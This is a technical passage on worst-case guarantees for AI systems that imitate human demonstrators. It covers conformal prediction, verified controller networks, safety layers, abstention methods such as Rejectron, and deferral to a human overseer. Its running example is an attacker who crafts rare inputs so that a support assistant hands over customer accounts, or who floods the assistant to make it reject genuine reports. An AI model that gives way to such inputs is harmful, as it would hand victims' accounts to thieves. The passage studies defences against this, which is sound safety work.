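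But the 95% is an average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

Each patient would like a prediction interval that has at least a 95% chance of containing the outcome for someone exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a known theorem that if a method guarantees this for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every case whose individual probability is zero. This is because, without an assumption of smoothness, the relationship between patients and outcomes might jump at exactly this patient, and no amount of data on other patients can exclude that.

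The support company has the same difficulty. To bound the divergence in a context, it needs to know how often the worker would hand over the account there, which is a conditional mean. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for conditional means and medians. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, inferring a conditional median is as hard as predicting the next observation.

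The theorem about prediction intervals does not apply to contexts with positive probability, such as the combinations on the menu form. If the company stages 1,350 requests for each of the 7,776 combinations, about 10.5 million in total, and the worker asks for proof every time, then with 99% confidence her handover rate is below 1% in every context at once. The handover rate of an assistant that always asks for proof is then within 1 percentage point of hers in every context. Free text has too many contexts to test each one this way.

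### Guarantees for groups

A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group of cases that isn't too rare. Barber and colleagues note that running the method at 99.5% coverage achieves this for groups that make up at least 10% of cases. Even if every miss falls in one such group, at most 5% of that group's cases are misses. The same reasoning bounds the average divergence within a group by the overall average divided by the group's probability. They then prove that if the cases are continuously distributed and the groups may be any sets, no method that works for every distribution can do essentially better.

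For groups as rare as transfer requests, which make up one email in 10,000, the easy method has to run at 99.9995% coverage. At that level, its prediction set contains every possible answer unless the company sets aside at least 199,999 examples, and it has only 100,000 records.

It helps to restrict the groups, for example to all cases within some distance of a given one. The difficulty depends on the *VC dimension* of the collection of groups, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For groups defined by distance in d dimensions, it is d + 1. Barber and colleagues describe a method whose prediction sets are nearly as narrow as possible for a method of its type if the VC dimension is much smaller than δn/log²n, where δ is the probability of the rarest group and n is the number of examples set aside. If the company summarised each email by 1,000 numbers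 and wanted groups as rare as one in 10,000, the formula gives roughly five billion emails, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, get exact results under a different restriction. They observe that coverage in every case is equivalent to coverage under every reweighting of the cases, and they let the user choose which reweightings matter. If these are combinations of a fixed, finite list of functions, their method guarantees the chosen level of coverage under all of them. The functions can indicate membership in groups, which may overlap.

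The method fits an error threshold that can vary with the functions on the list. It includes the new case in the fit and treats it like the others. At the best fit, the weighted miss rate matches the target under every reweighting on the list. The new case is interchangeable with the old ones, so its chance of being a miss also matches the target under those reweightings.

For a collection of groups, the coverage within each group is at least the target. If the errors are continuously distributed, it exceeds the target by at most

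(number of groups) / ( (n + 1) × probability of the group )

With 20 groups, 100,000 emails and a target of 95%, coverage for a group that makes up 1% of emails is between 95% and 97%. For transfer requests, the upper bound is 200 percentage points above the target, so it places no limit on coverage. The lower bound of 95% still holds, but this may be only because the prediction set includes everything.

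Exact coverage is impossible for richer collections of reweightings. With more adjustable functions than examples, the fit passes through every point and the prediction set again contains every answer. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise complicated thresholds, accept some error in coverage, and estimate that error for any reweighting of interest. A company could use this to learn that coverage is poor for a certain kind of customer, if it thinks to check them.

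All these guarantees average over the draw of the examples set aside as well as over new cases, so they don't apply to one finished system at one input. A prediction set also settles the assistant's action only when it contains a single option. If the set for an email contains both "asks for proof" and "hands over", an assistant that must always act still has to pick one.

### Networks that imitate controllers

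Engineers have come closer to a uniform guarantee with demonstrators that aren't human. One such demonstrator is *model predictive control*, which steers a machine by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem to find the best next input. It comes with proofs of stability but can be too slow for fast machines, so engineers train a network to imitate it.

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues first design a controller that keeps the system stable and within its limits even if every input is off by up to η, which doesn't have to be tiny. If the network that imitates this controller is always within η of it, the same safety proof applies to the network.

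Their example is a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of two numbers, temperature and concentration. They chose η = 0.0051 and trained a small network on 1.6 million examples. Then they ran the network from 34,980 random starting states and checked whether it stayed within η of the controller at every step until the reactor was close to its target. It did so in 99.87% of runs. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, turns this into a guarantee:

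0.9987 − √( ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 34,980) ) ≈ 0.990

With 99% confidence, the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states.

So the check covers most states but not all. It found about 45 starting states from which the network exceeded the tolerance at some point. The reactor may still have behaved well in those runs, but the proof doesn't apply to them, and someone who could choose the starting state could choose one of these. The procedure took about 500 hours on an ordinary computer, and the network is over 200 times faster than the original controller.

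In a later paper, some of the same researchers replaced the sampling check with a bound at every state. Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, use *kernel interpolation*, a method that draws a smooth function through exact samples. Its error at a state x is at most

P(x) × √( ‖f‖² − ‖h‖² )

Here P(x) depends only on where the samples are and is zero at each of them. The norms ‖f‖ and ‖h‖ measure how complicated the controller and its approximation are. The algorithm keeps dividing up the state space and adding samples until the bound is below the tolerance everywhere. For the reactor this took nine hours.

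The uniform bound again depends on smoothness assumptions. The controller must belong to the family of functions the method can handle, and someone has to know the controller's complexity ‖f‖, which Tokmak and colleagues estimate with a heuristic. The algorithm also samples the corners of cubes, and a cube has four corners in two dimensions but about 10³⁰ in a hundred. Finally, the algorithm needs exact answers at any state it picks, which a human demonstrator cannot give.

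Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, bound the difference between a neural network and the controller it imitates without sampling inputs. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off, and once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Many controllers have a similar structure. The largest difference between the network and the controller can therefore be found by solving an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, plus some for the controller. If a solver finds the optimum, the resulting bound holds for every input in the range.

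A network with 100 such neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, though solvers can discard most of them without checking each one. Schwan and colleagues note that tighter limits on each neuron's input let the solver discard more, and *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) applies this idea to larger problems. Schwan and colleagues tested their own method on a controller for a power converter, which is far smaller than a language model.

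*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021), which also computes the worst-case error exactly, discusses whether a limit on that error is too strict. An error slightly above the limit causes instability only if it occurs in the most unfavourable place, which is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating a small excess in a machine that nobody is trying to sabotage. The argument is weaker for an assistant that receives email from thieves, because the errors that matter will be the ones in unfavourable places.

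### Restricting what the imitator can do

A developer can also remove harmful actions without bounding the divergence. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) train a system to imitate human drivers on a highway. Each action the system proposes goes through a *safety layer*, a final step that maps it to an action in a certified set.

An action counts as safe if, after taking it, the car still has some way to avoid a collision whatever the other drivers do. Formally, let the safety cost of a state be positive if there is a collision. The cost of action a in state s is

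w(s, a) = min over the car's later policies, max over the others' behaviour, max over future times, of the safety cost

and a is safe if w(s, a) ≤ 0. After a safe action there is always another safe action available, because the policy that achieves the minimum provides one.

The system can't check every possible action, so it checks a sample. For each one, it looks for a simple manoeuvre, such as an emergency brake, that would still keep the car safe afterwards. It then uses smoothness to certify nearby actions. If w is −0.5 for some action and changes by at most γ per unit of distance, every action within 0.5/γ is safe too. Geiger and Straehle show that γ is at most α max(1, β^T), where α and β limit how quickly the safety cost and the car's motion can change, and T is the number of steps. If α is 1, β is 1.1 and T is 50, this bound is about 117, so each check certifies only a small neighbourhood.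 They also give a second method, for simpler dynamics, that certifies a whole region of actions by checking only its corners.

Smoothness is a much better assumption here than it was for emails, because it has to hold for the physics of cars and for an action with few dimensions, but not for the judgement of human drivers.

The result is a limit on harm in every state the model covers, not a bound on divergence. If human drivers sometimes drive unsafely, the layer makes the imitator less like them, and Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that this can make traffic simulations less realistic. They also prove that if the imitator trains with the layer, the imitation error grows linearly with the length of the drive. If the developer adds the layer only after training, the error can grow quadratically, because the layer may steer the car into situations the imitator never learned to handle. On recorded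 highway data, the full method imitated drivers nearly as well as comparable systems without safety constraints.

The support company could similarly have its software refuse to move any account unless the database records a completed identity check. Without that check, the transfer will fail regardless of what the assistant has learned about order number 20418833. This is a uniform guarantee against one harm, and probably the cheapest one the company can get.

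It works because a few lines of code can define the harm. The assistant might instead tell the thief which questions the identity check will ask, or reveal enough about the customer for him to answer them. To block that, the company would need a rule that decides, for any reply in any thread, whether it reveals too much.

### Who writes the specification?

The controller networks and the safety layer both depend on a *specification*, an exact description of correct or safe behaviour that a computer can evaluate for any input. Hertneck and colleagues use the original controller as the specification, since it gives the right answer for every state. Geiger and Straehle assume they know how cars move and how to recognise a collision, although they can treat uncertainty about the motion as part of the other drivers' behaviour. Nobody has such a specification for what a conscientious support worker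 would write.

In his 2018 discussion of worst-case guarantees, Christiano suggests addressing this problem by using a model of the human overseer as the specification. The model would be too slow for everyday use, but developers would need it only for verification in advance. They could train this slow, reliable model and a fast imitator, then prove that the two agree on all inputs. Christiano writes that this "could distill a very slow reliable model into a fast reliable model".

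He admits that this moves the problem to the model of the overseer. The triangle inequality shows how much of it is left. In every context,

TV(imitator, human) ≤ TV(imitator, slow model) + TV(slow model, human)

Verification can make the first term small in every context. The second term is the gap between a human and a model trained to imitate her, so it has only an average-case guarantee. If the slow model hands over the account when given one particular order number, a verified copy of it does too. Christiano hopes to start with a narrow range of questions or with weaker models, where worst-case guarantees are more feasible, and build up to more capable overseers. This would help if developers could establish the first trusted model by some means other than average-case imitation.

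A reader of Christiano's post thought that the lack of a specification ruled out verification unless it was combined with other methods. Verification techniques mostly assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, and a model of a human is slow to query and uses a lot of compute. Someone would also have to extend the model to all possible inputs. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more compute than the imitator, verification should take only somewhat more compute too. The reader then argued that verification needs orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that this ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex.

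Christiano was not convinced. Verification might add little to the total resources needed if the required property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model close to any given one has it, and the task itself uses almost all of the network's capacity. The reader agreed that the resources needed for verification were not a clear obstruction. "Never hand over an account without proof" might be easy to satisfy in this sense. But a uniform bound on divergence requires the model to reply as the worker would, which is as hard as the task itself, so the argument does not apply to it.

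Christiano also suggests replacing the full specification with a program that only recognises catastrophes. To prove that no input causes one, a developer could consider a larger set of imaginary attacks, in which the values inside the network can vary more freely than any real input would allow. If none of these attacks succeeds, no real input can either, and the proof may be much shorter because it doesn't have to check each input. But the program must then also judge attacks that don't correspond to any real input. Christiano doesn't consider any of his suggestions for finding a specification satisfactory on its own.

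The model could also prove that each of its answers is correct. If someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the model can answer 21 and add that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. A simple program checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both must then divide 21, so 21 is the greatest common divisor. No wrong answer can pass this check on any input. This guarantee depends on the checking program, and training affects only how often the model produces a valid proof.

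Requiring the model to prove its answers correct also takes a specification, because the checking program needs a definition of a correct answer. A support assistant could prove that a customer completed an identity check, but there is no known way to prove that a reply is what the worker would have written. And if the model can't find a valid proof, the system has to withhold the answer, so it no longer acts in every context.

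## What can be guaranteed on arbitrary inputs if the imitator may abstain?

An assistant could avoid ever giving away an account by never replying, so a useful guarantee for an imitator that may abstain must limit both the harm the imitator does when it acts and how often it abstains.

Most theorems of this kind concern *classifiers*, which give each input one of two labels, and assume that every input has one correct label. Suppose the support worker flags a refund request as suspicious if the amount lies in a certain interval, and the assistant must learn this interval from her records.

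### Acting only where all candidates agree

Suppose the flagged requests in the records range from $481 to $499, and the nearest amounts she let through are $478 and $501. Every interval that fits these records includes all amounts from $481 to $499 and excludes those up to $478 and from $501 upward, so the assistant can safely act on all of these. Between $478 and $481, and between $499 and $501, some fitting intervals include the requested amount and others don't, so the assistant abstains.

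The oldest rule for safe abstention is to act only if every hypothesis consistent with the data gives the same answer. Under realizability, an imitator that follows this rule never makes a mistake, no matter who chose the input, because the worker's own interval is one of the consistent hypotheses and so any answer they all give is also hers.

In this example the rule also rarely abstains. If a new request comes from the same distribution as the 100,000 recorded ones, each of the 100,001 requests is equally likely to be the new one. The rule abstains only if the new amount lies in a gap, and that can happen only if it is the lowest or highest flagged amount of the 100,001, or the nearest unflagged amount on either side. The probability of abstaining is therefore at most 4 in 100,001. At 2,000 refund requests a day, the assistant would abstain at most about once every 12 days on average.

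But suppose the records contain no flagged requests. Any new amount lies in some tiny interval that contains none of the recorded amounts, so some hypothesis consistent with the records flags it. The assistant therefore abstains on every amount that isn't in the records. Kalai and Kanade note that this can happen even if deployment is exactly like training.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, describe a quantity, the *star number*, that determines when the rule can avoid abstaining too often. It is the largest number of inputs for which some hypothesis can be changed on any one of them without changing its answers on the others. The star number is 2 for a single cutoff and infinite for intervals, since a hypothesis that flags nothing can be changed to flag any one amount. If the star number is infinite, there are distributions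 for which the share of abstentions doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates.

This rule can make an imitator abstain on almost every input. Suppose the hypotheses include, for each of the company's 100 million order numbers, a policy that copies the worker except on that number. The rule then abstains on every order number that isn't in the records. With 100,000 records, it abstains on at least 99.9% of emails, which blocks the thief who knows a bad order number but also nearly all customers.

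### "I don't know" as an answer

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, formalized the rule. They call a learning method *reliable* if the program it produces outputs "yes" or "no" only when that answer is correct, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". A method whose program always outputs "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require the method to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability over the training examples, its program outputs "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs.

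Their example is the question of who counts as a dependent for tax purposes. A teacher breaks the definition into simple pieces, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one piece per lesson. In each lesson, the learner keeps every simple formula that fits the examples and gives an answer for that piece only on inputs where all those formulas agree. The finished program can output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died.

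Short lessons help this rule a great deal by keeping the number of candidate formulas small. Suppose there are K candidates, and each one that fits the data is wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of inputs. They may all be wrong on different inputs, so the rule may abstain on up to Kε′ of inputs. If K is 1,000, keeping abstentions to at most 1% requires an ε′ of 0.001%, which takes about 1.2 million examples at 99% confidence. The data this rule requires can grow with the number of policies, which is extremely large for a neural network, whereas the data required by Foster and colleagues' average-case bound grows with the logarithm of that number.

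*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework for learners whose exploration affects which examples they see. The learner must answer accurately or say "I don't know", and the theory bounds how often it abstains, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The bound can be as large as the number of possible inputs. Suppose the worker approves refunds up to some limit, and requests arrive for 1 cent, 2 cents, 3 cents and so on up to $100. If she approves them all, no approval tells the learner whether she will approve the next amount, so it says "I don't know" 10,000 times.

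*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, combines this requirement with an allowance for a few mistakes, in a framework for learners that also receive a teacher's demonstrations. This allowance can greatly reduce the number of abstentions.

### An attacker who repeats one mistake

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider an attacker who knows everything about a trained classifier. If he finds one input it misclassifies, he can send that input repeatedly, and the error rate approaches 100%. Abstention doesn't help if the system decides in advance which inputs to reject, because he needs only one mistake among the inputs it accepts.

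A system that sees a batch of new inputs before it decides can detect, without their correct labels, that one kind has become suspiciously common. Suppose again that the records contain no flagged refund requests, and 100,000 new requests have arrived. The worker's interval must lie in a gap between two neighbouring recorded amounts. The assistant abstains on all requests in any gap that contains more than 20 new ones, and lets the rest through. It makes at most 20 mistakes, whoever chose the requests. If the new requests come from the same distribution as the old ones, it abstains on only about one of the 100,000 on average, whereas the oldest rule would have abstained on nearly all of them.

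Abstention is still necessary. If every recorded request is for $20, the assistant can't learn from the records, or from unlabelled requests, what to do about a request for $490.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a goal called *PQ learning*. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to act. If f is the true labelling rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ it must satisfy

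Pr_P[ x ∉ S ] + Pr_Q[ x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

for every P, every Q and every f in the class of hypotheses. The first term counts rejections in training conditions, and the second counts errors in deployment.

The definition doesn't directly limit rejections in deployment. No such limit is possible in general, because Q may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. What Goldwasser and colleagues can prove is

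Pr_Q[ x ∉ S ] ≤ Pr_P[ x ∉ S ] + TV(P, Q)

where TV(P, Q) is the total variation between the two distributions of inputs. The reason is that one can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and then changing it with probability TV(P, Q).

This bound can be weak for long texts even without an attacker. In the example from the section on coverage, customers' vocabulary shifts slightly. The total variation distance between old and new customers' emails is about 0.38 for 100-word emails and about 0.89 for 1,000-word emails, so in the longer case the bound allows the assistant to ignore 89% of customers.

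### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Their algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Look for another hypothesis c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ. Then repeat the search on the inputs that remain.
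4. Stop when no such hypothesis is left.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. An ordinary training procedure can perform the search by training on an artificial dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each training example with h's label, and one copy of each remaining new input with the opposite label. The hypothesis with the fewest errors on this dataset is the required c.

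The true rule f agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always one of the candidates for c. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted inputs in the batch, f would disagree with it there and the search would continue, so h makes few errors on those inputs when the algorithm stops. The algorithm also rarely rejects new inputs from P, because they resemble the training examples, which it never rejects.

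The oldest rule abstains on any input where two hypotheses consistent with the data disagree. Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few of the new inputs, so it can act much more often but will sometimes be wrong.

If d is the VC dimension of the class of hypotheses, Rejectron limits the errors under Q to 2ε* and the rejections under P to ε*, where

ε* = √( 8d log(2n) / n ) + 8 log(16/δ) / n

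Here are the limits at 99% confidence, for intervals (d = 2) and for a richer class.

| Labelled examples | Errors under Q, d = 2 | Rejections under P, d = 2 | Errors under Q, d = 1,000 | Rejections under P, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 9% | 4.5% | useless | 99% |
| 10⁶ | 3.1% | 1.5% | 68% | 34% |
| 10⁸ | 0.35% | 0.17% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The limits are weak for rare harms. Even for intervals, limiting errors to one in a million takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ labelled examples. More importantly, the guarantee is an average over Q. A thief who floods the company with copies of one bad email will be caught, but he needs only one success, and sending the email once among 100,000 honest ones keeps him well within the permitted error rate.

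Rejectron also needs the whole batch of inputs before it acts. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some applications can review decisions afterwards, for example with a daily check for offensive images. A support company could hold account transfer requests overnight, but reviewing them after the transfer would be too late.

### Why the rate cannot be much better

When deployment inputs follow the training distribution, the error rate of ordinary learning shrinks roughly as d/n. Rejectron's shrinks only as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate for every class.

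An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of email, each with probability 1 in 100,000 in training. The worker treats ten of them as suspicious, and nobody knows which ten. Each kind has a 37% chance of being missing from 100,000 records. Suppose also that every deployment email is one of these rare kinds.

If the assistant lets the missing kinds through, it is wrong about 1% of them, which is 0.37% of deployment emails. If it abstains on them, it rejects 0.37% of emails in training conditions. Abstaining on only some of them exchanges one loss for the other, so the total stays at 0.37%. This total is 0.37 times √(d/n), with d = 10 and n = 100,000. More unlabelled emails wouldn't help, because the assistant can't learn from them which kinds are suspicious.

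The guarantees are weaker if no hypothesis fits exactly. Suppose the best one is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, in both training and deployment. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can then guarantee a total of errors and rejections below √(η/8). If η is one in a million, this lower bound is 0.035%, about 350 times η. With unlimited data, Rejectron's upper bounds are 0.28% for errors and 0.57% for rejections. Realizability is therefore at least as important here as it was for the average-case bounds.

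### Letters that the classifier had never seen

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of their method on images of handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and made two test sets, each half ordinary lowercase letters. The other half was capital letters in the first set and an attacker's images in the second. The attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of it, changing a single pixel slightly in each.

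Their method trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and rejected whatever looked too much like a test image. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on either test set and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an earlier system that decides what to reject without seeing test images, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but 76.8% on the set with repeated mistakes.

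The experiment confirms that using unlabelled test inputs can defeat this attack. The attack was easy to detect, though, because near-copies of eight images made up half of the test set.

### A fixed price for silence

Kalai and Kanade count an error as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a smaller fixed loss α. Their method looks at all the hypotheses that fit the training data and chooses where to abstain so that the worst loss under any of them is as small as possible. Its expected loss on the batch is at most

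α TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

For intervals and 100,000 examples, the second term is 0.07%. If α is 0.05 and the total variation is 0.1, the whole bound is about 0.6%. The second term has no square root, because the method doesn't have to limit rejections under P separately.

Another version of the theorem covers an attacker who replaces some of the emails in a batch. With 100,000 emails, the total loss is at most about 77 plus α for each replaced email, at 99% confidence. This bound works well for a company that counts its total losses, but it doesn't rule out an attacker replacing ten emails and getting an account with each one.

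### Attacks mixed into ordinary traffic

Goel and colleagues remove the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, and in each round an adversary may replace the natural input with one of his own. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but it never finds out whether the input was natural. Every mistake counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was natural.

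For a single cutoff, the oldest rule makes no mistakes and abstains on at most 2 log T natural inputs in T rounds, however many inputs the adversary injects. When T is 100,000, that is about 23 abstentions. For intervals, they suggest a rule that predicts more readily. If the new amount lies between two recorded amounts with the same label, the assistant predicts that label; otherwise it abstains. If the worker flags only one interval, this rule makes at most one mistake, because the mistake reveals where the interval is.

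The general algorithm also learns from its mistakes. It measures the flexibility of the remaining hypotheses by the probability that they can label a few random natural inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it calculates how much flexibility would remain after each answer. If both answers would leave at least 60% of the current flexibility, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least 40%.

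Over T rounds, the algorithm makes at most d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d natural inputs, on average. With d = 10 and T = 100,000, those bounds are about 1,150 and 60. The algorithm has to know the distribution of natural inputs, and nobody knows that distribution for customer emails. For classes with d = 1, Goel and colleagues have a method that doesn't need the distribution, and its total error is of order √(T log T).

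These results are impressive for settings where learning from a mistake makes up for the harm it does. They are less useful when the harm can't be undone, such as when a company lets a thief take a customer's account and the customer never gets it back, even if the company learns from the mistake.

Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects some inaccuracies in these arguments and extends the approach to cutoffs with random label errors. The main difficulty is deciding when to update, because a noisy label may be wrong, so one example can't rule out a hypothesis for good as it can when labels are exact.

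### Do the theorems apply to people?

*Reliable prediction* describes a desirable model of a person, one that predicts her answers where its predictions are reliable and gathers more training data elsewhere. The theorems above don't yet provide this, because they assume each input has a single correct label. That assumption fails for the support worker, who hands over an account in 1% of transfer requests and can answer a thank-you note in many equally good ways.

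One could treat the worker's failures to ask for proof as noise. Goldwasser and colleagues show that Rejectron can handle labels that are wrong with probability below one half, if it first receives enough extra examples to correct them. The number of extra examples grows with n². An assistant that learned this way would always ask for proof, which is safer than copying the worker. But the approach fails for thank-you notes, because no single reply would be chosen more than half the time.

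Her variation may also follow a pattern. *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* distinguishes noise from structured uncertainty, such as when days with nearly identical weather conditions have nearly the same chance of rain. The worker's handover rate is structured in this sense if she is more careless late in the day. For random labels whose average is a linear function of the input, Kalai and Kanade bound the squared error in that average by α TV(P, Q) plus a constant times log n/√n. With 100,000 examples, the last term is 0.036 even if the constant is 1, so the bound allows an error of 19 percentage points in a handover rate.

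A definition for imitators could count divergence in place of errors:

Pr_P[ x ∉ S ] + Σ Q(x) TV(x) ≤ ε, with the sum over x in S

Proving such a guarantee would require a new definition of "consistent with the data", because the data rule out almost no policy completely. For example, ten recorded demands for proof are compatible with handover rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. One option is to count a policy as consistent if the records are nearly as probable under it as under the best-fitting policy. With a suitable cutoff, the worker's own policy very probably qualifies. The argument of Foster and colleagues also shows that every qualifying policy is close to hers on average in training contexts.

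If each email counts as a separate rollout, Rejectron could work with these plausible policies roughly as follows. It looks for a plausible policy whose total variation from the best-fitting policy exceeds 0.1 in more than a tenth of the new contexts. It rejects the contexts where the two differ that much, then repeats the search on the rest. Within ten rounds, no such policy is left. Leaving out the rejected contexts, the worker's own policy therefore differs that much from the best-fitting policy in at most a tenth of the new contexts, and the average divergence over the batch is at most 0.2. If log(|Π|/δ) is 1,000 and there are 100 million demonstrations, each round rejects at most 1% of training contexts, so ten rounds reject at most 10%.

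These limits are poor for so much data, and making them ten times smaller would take 10,000 times as many demonstrations. A better method may exist, but it would also have to be practical. Rejectron trains on opposite labels, which has no obvious counterpart when there are thousands of possible replies, so the company would probably need to sort replies into categories first.

Rejectron also must be given the new contexts before it chooses S, but in an email thread, the later messages don't exist until the assistant has replied to the earlier ones. The choice of S affects which messages arrive, and a theorem for imitators would have to cover this feedback. *Learning When to Stop* by Goel, Pei and Wang studies imitators that abstain partway through a task. Heinzler's extension handles randomness, but only for a single cutoff and when there is a correct label underlying the noise.

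### When silence does harm

All these guarantees treat abstention as harmless, or at least less harmful than a mistake. Suppose a thief has just taken over a customer's account, and she emails the company from an unfamiliar address to ask it to freeze the account. Such emails are rare and resemble fraud, so a cautious assistant is likely to abstain. If no one else answers, the thief has more time to use the account.

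When abstaining is almost as harmful as making a mistake, α in Kalai and Kanade's bound is close to 1. At α = 1, the bound is essentially the total variation plus a small term, which is no better than the ordinary learning guarantee for a classifier that always acts. Abstaining therefore improves the guarantee only if it is less harmful than a mistake.

Rejections, like divergence, can concentrate on a few people. If the assistant rejects 1% of emails in training conditions, it may reject every email from a group of customers who write 1% of them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where training data underrepresents some group. Their example is software that guesses gender from photographs and is much less accurate for dark-skinned faces. They would rather collect more diverse data, or not use machine learning at all, and they worry that abstention gives designers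 an excuse not to collect that data.

An attacker may be able to make the assistant abstain on real emails. If he floods the company with fake reports of stolen accounts, an algorithm that looks for suspiciously common emails may start rejecting the real reports too. The limit on rejections under P still holds, but theft reports are such a small share of ordinary email that the assistant could reject all of them without exceeding it.

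Some machines cannot safely abstain by doing nothing. A self-driving car that stopped steering would crash. Goel and colleagues suggest that a car in unfamiliar weather should instead defer, by handing control to its driver.

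## What does deferring to the human guarantee?

When an assistant defers, the human answers instead, so a customer whose account has just been stolen still gets a reply. Her answer also gives the assistant a new demonstration in the kind of context that made it unsure. But answering takes her time, and an assistant that always asked would copy her perfectly without saving her any. A useful theorem must therefore bound both the harm and the number of questions.

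The imitator also needs a rule for when to ask the human. Cohen and colleagues' imitator compares several policies the human might plausibly be following and asks when they disagree. Plaut and colleagues' imitator asks when a context is too far from the ones where it has already seen the human act.

### Acting on the lowest plausible probability

The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' paper starts with a list of candidate policies for the human demonstrator. Each candidate has a positive *prior weight*, and the weights add up to 1. The list can be infinite. For example, it could contain every computer program that outputs a policy, with less weight on longer programs. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. The imitator doesn't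 treat its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator.

In each new context, the imitator does the following:

1. Rank the candidates by their current weight. Keep a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. The developer chooses α, and the candidates that remain form the *top set*.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it.
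3. Take each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability θ, let the human choose.

Suppose a transfer request arrives and the top set contains three candidates, which hand over the account in 1%, 5% and 10% of such requests. The assistant takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the three assigns to it, so it hands over the account with probability 1% and asks for proof with probability 90%. It defers to the worker with the remaining 9% probability.

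### At most twice the human's probability

Let m(a | x) be the total probability of action a in context x, whether the imitator takes it or the human does after a query. If the human's true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability in the set can't exceed hers, so

m(a | x) ≤ d(a | x) + θ(x) d(a | x) = (1 + θ(x)) d(a | x)

This inequality is central to Cohen and colleagues' strongest theorems. In the example, if the worker's true handover rate is 1%, the total rate is 1% + 9% × 1% = 1.09%, which equals the bound. The query probability is at most 1, so no action becomes more than twice as likely as it would be with the human in charge.

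The bound multiplies the human's probability instead of adding to it, which makes it far better for rare harms than the average-case bounds. Anything she would never do therefore still has probability zero. If she would do something with probability one in a billion, the total probability is at most two in a billion, whereas the average-case theorem of Foster and colleagues, with 100 million demonstrations, allowed about 20,000 times the human's rate.

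Suppose the top set contains the worker's true policy and the imitator with the bad order number, which copies her except on order 20418833, where it almost always hands over the account. When an email quotes that number, the lower of the two policies' probabilities is 1% for a handover and about 0.1% for asking for proof. The assistant defers with the remaining 98.9% probability, and the total chance of a handover, by the assistant or the worker, is just under 2%.

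As long as the human's policy is in the top set, the bound holds for every email a thief could send next. The weights depend only on how the human has acted so far, so the thief's current email cannot remove her policy from that set.

Deferral is less efficient when the policies disagree about harmless things. If one policy opens 50% of its emails with "Hi" and the rest with "Hello", and another opens 90% with "Hi", the assistant defers 40% of the time over a greeting. Sorting replies into categories first would avoid this.

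### Keeping the true policy in the top set

Everything depends on the human's policy staying in the top set. Let w be its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in any environment,

probability that the true policy is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w

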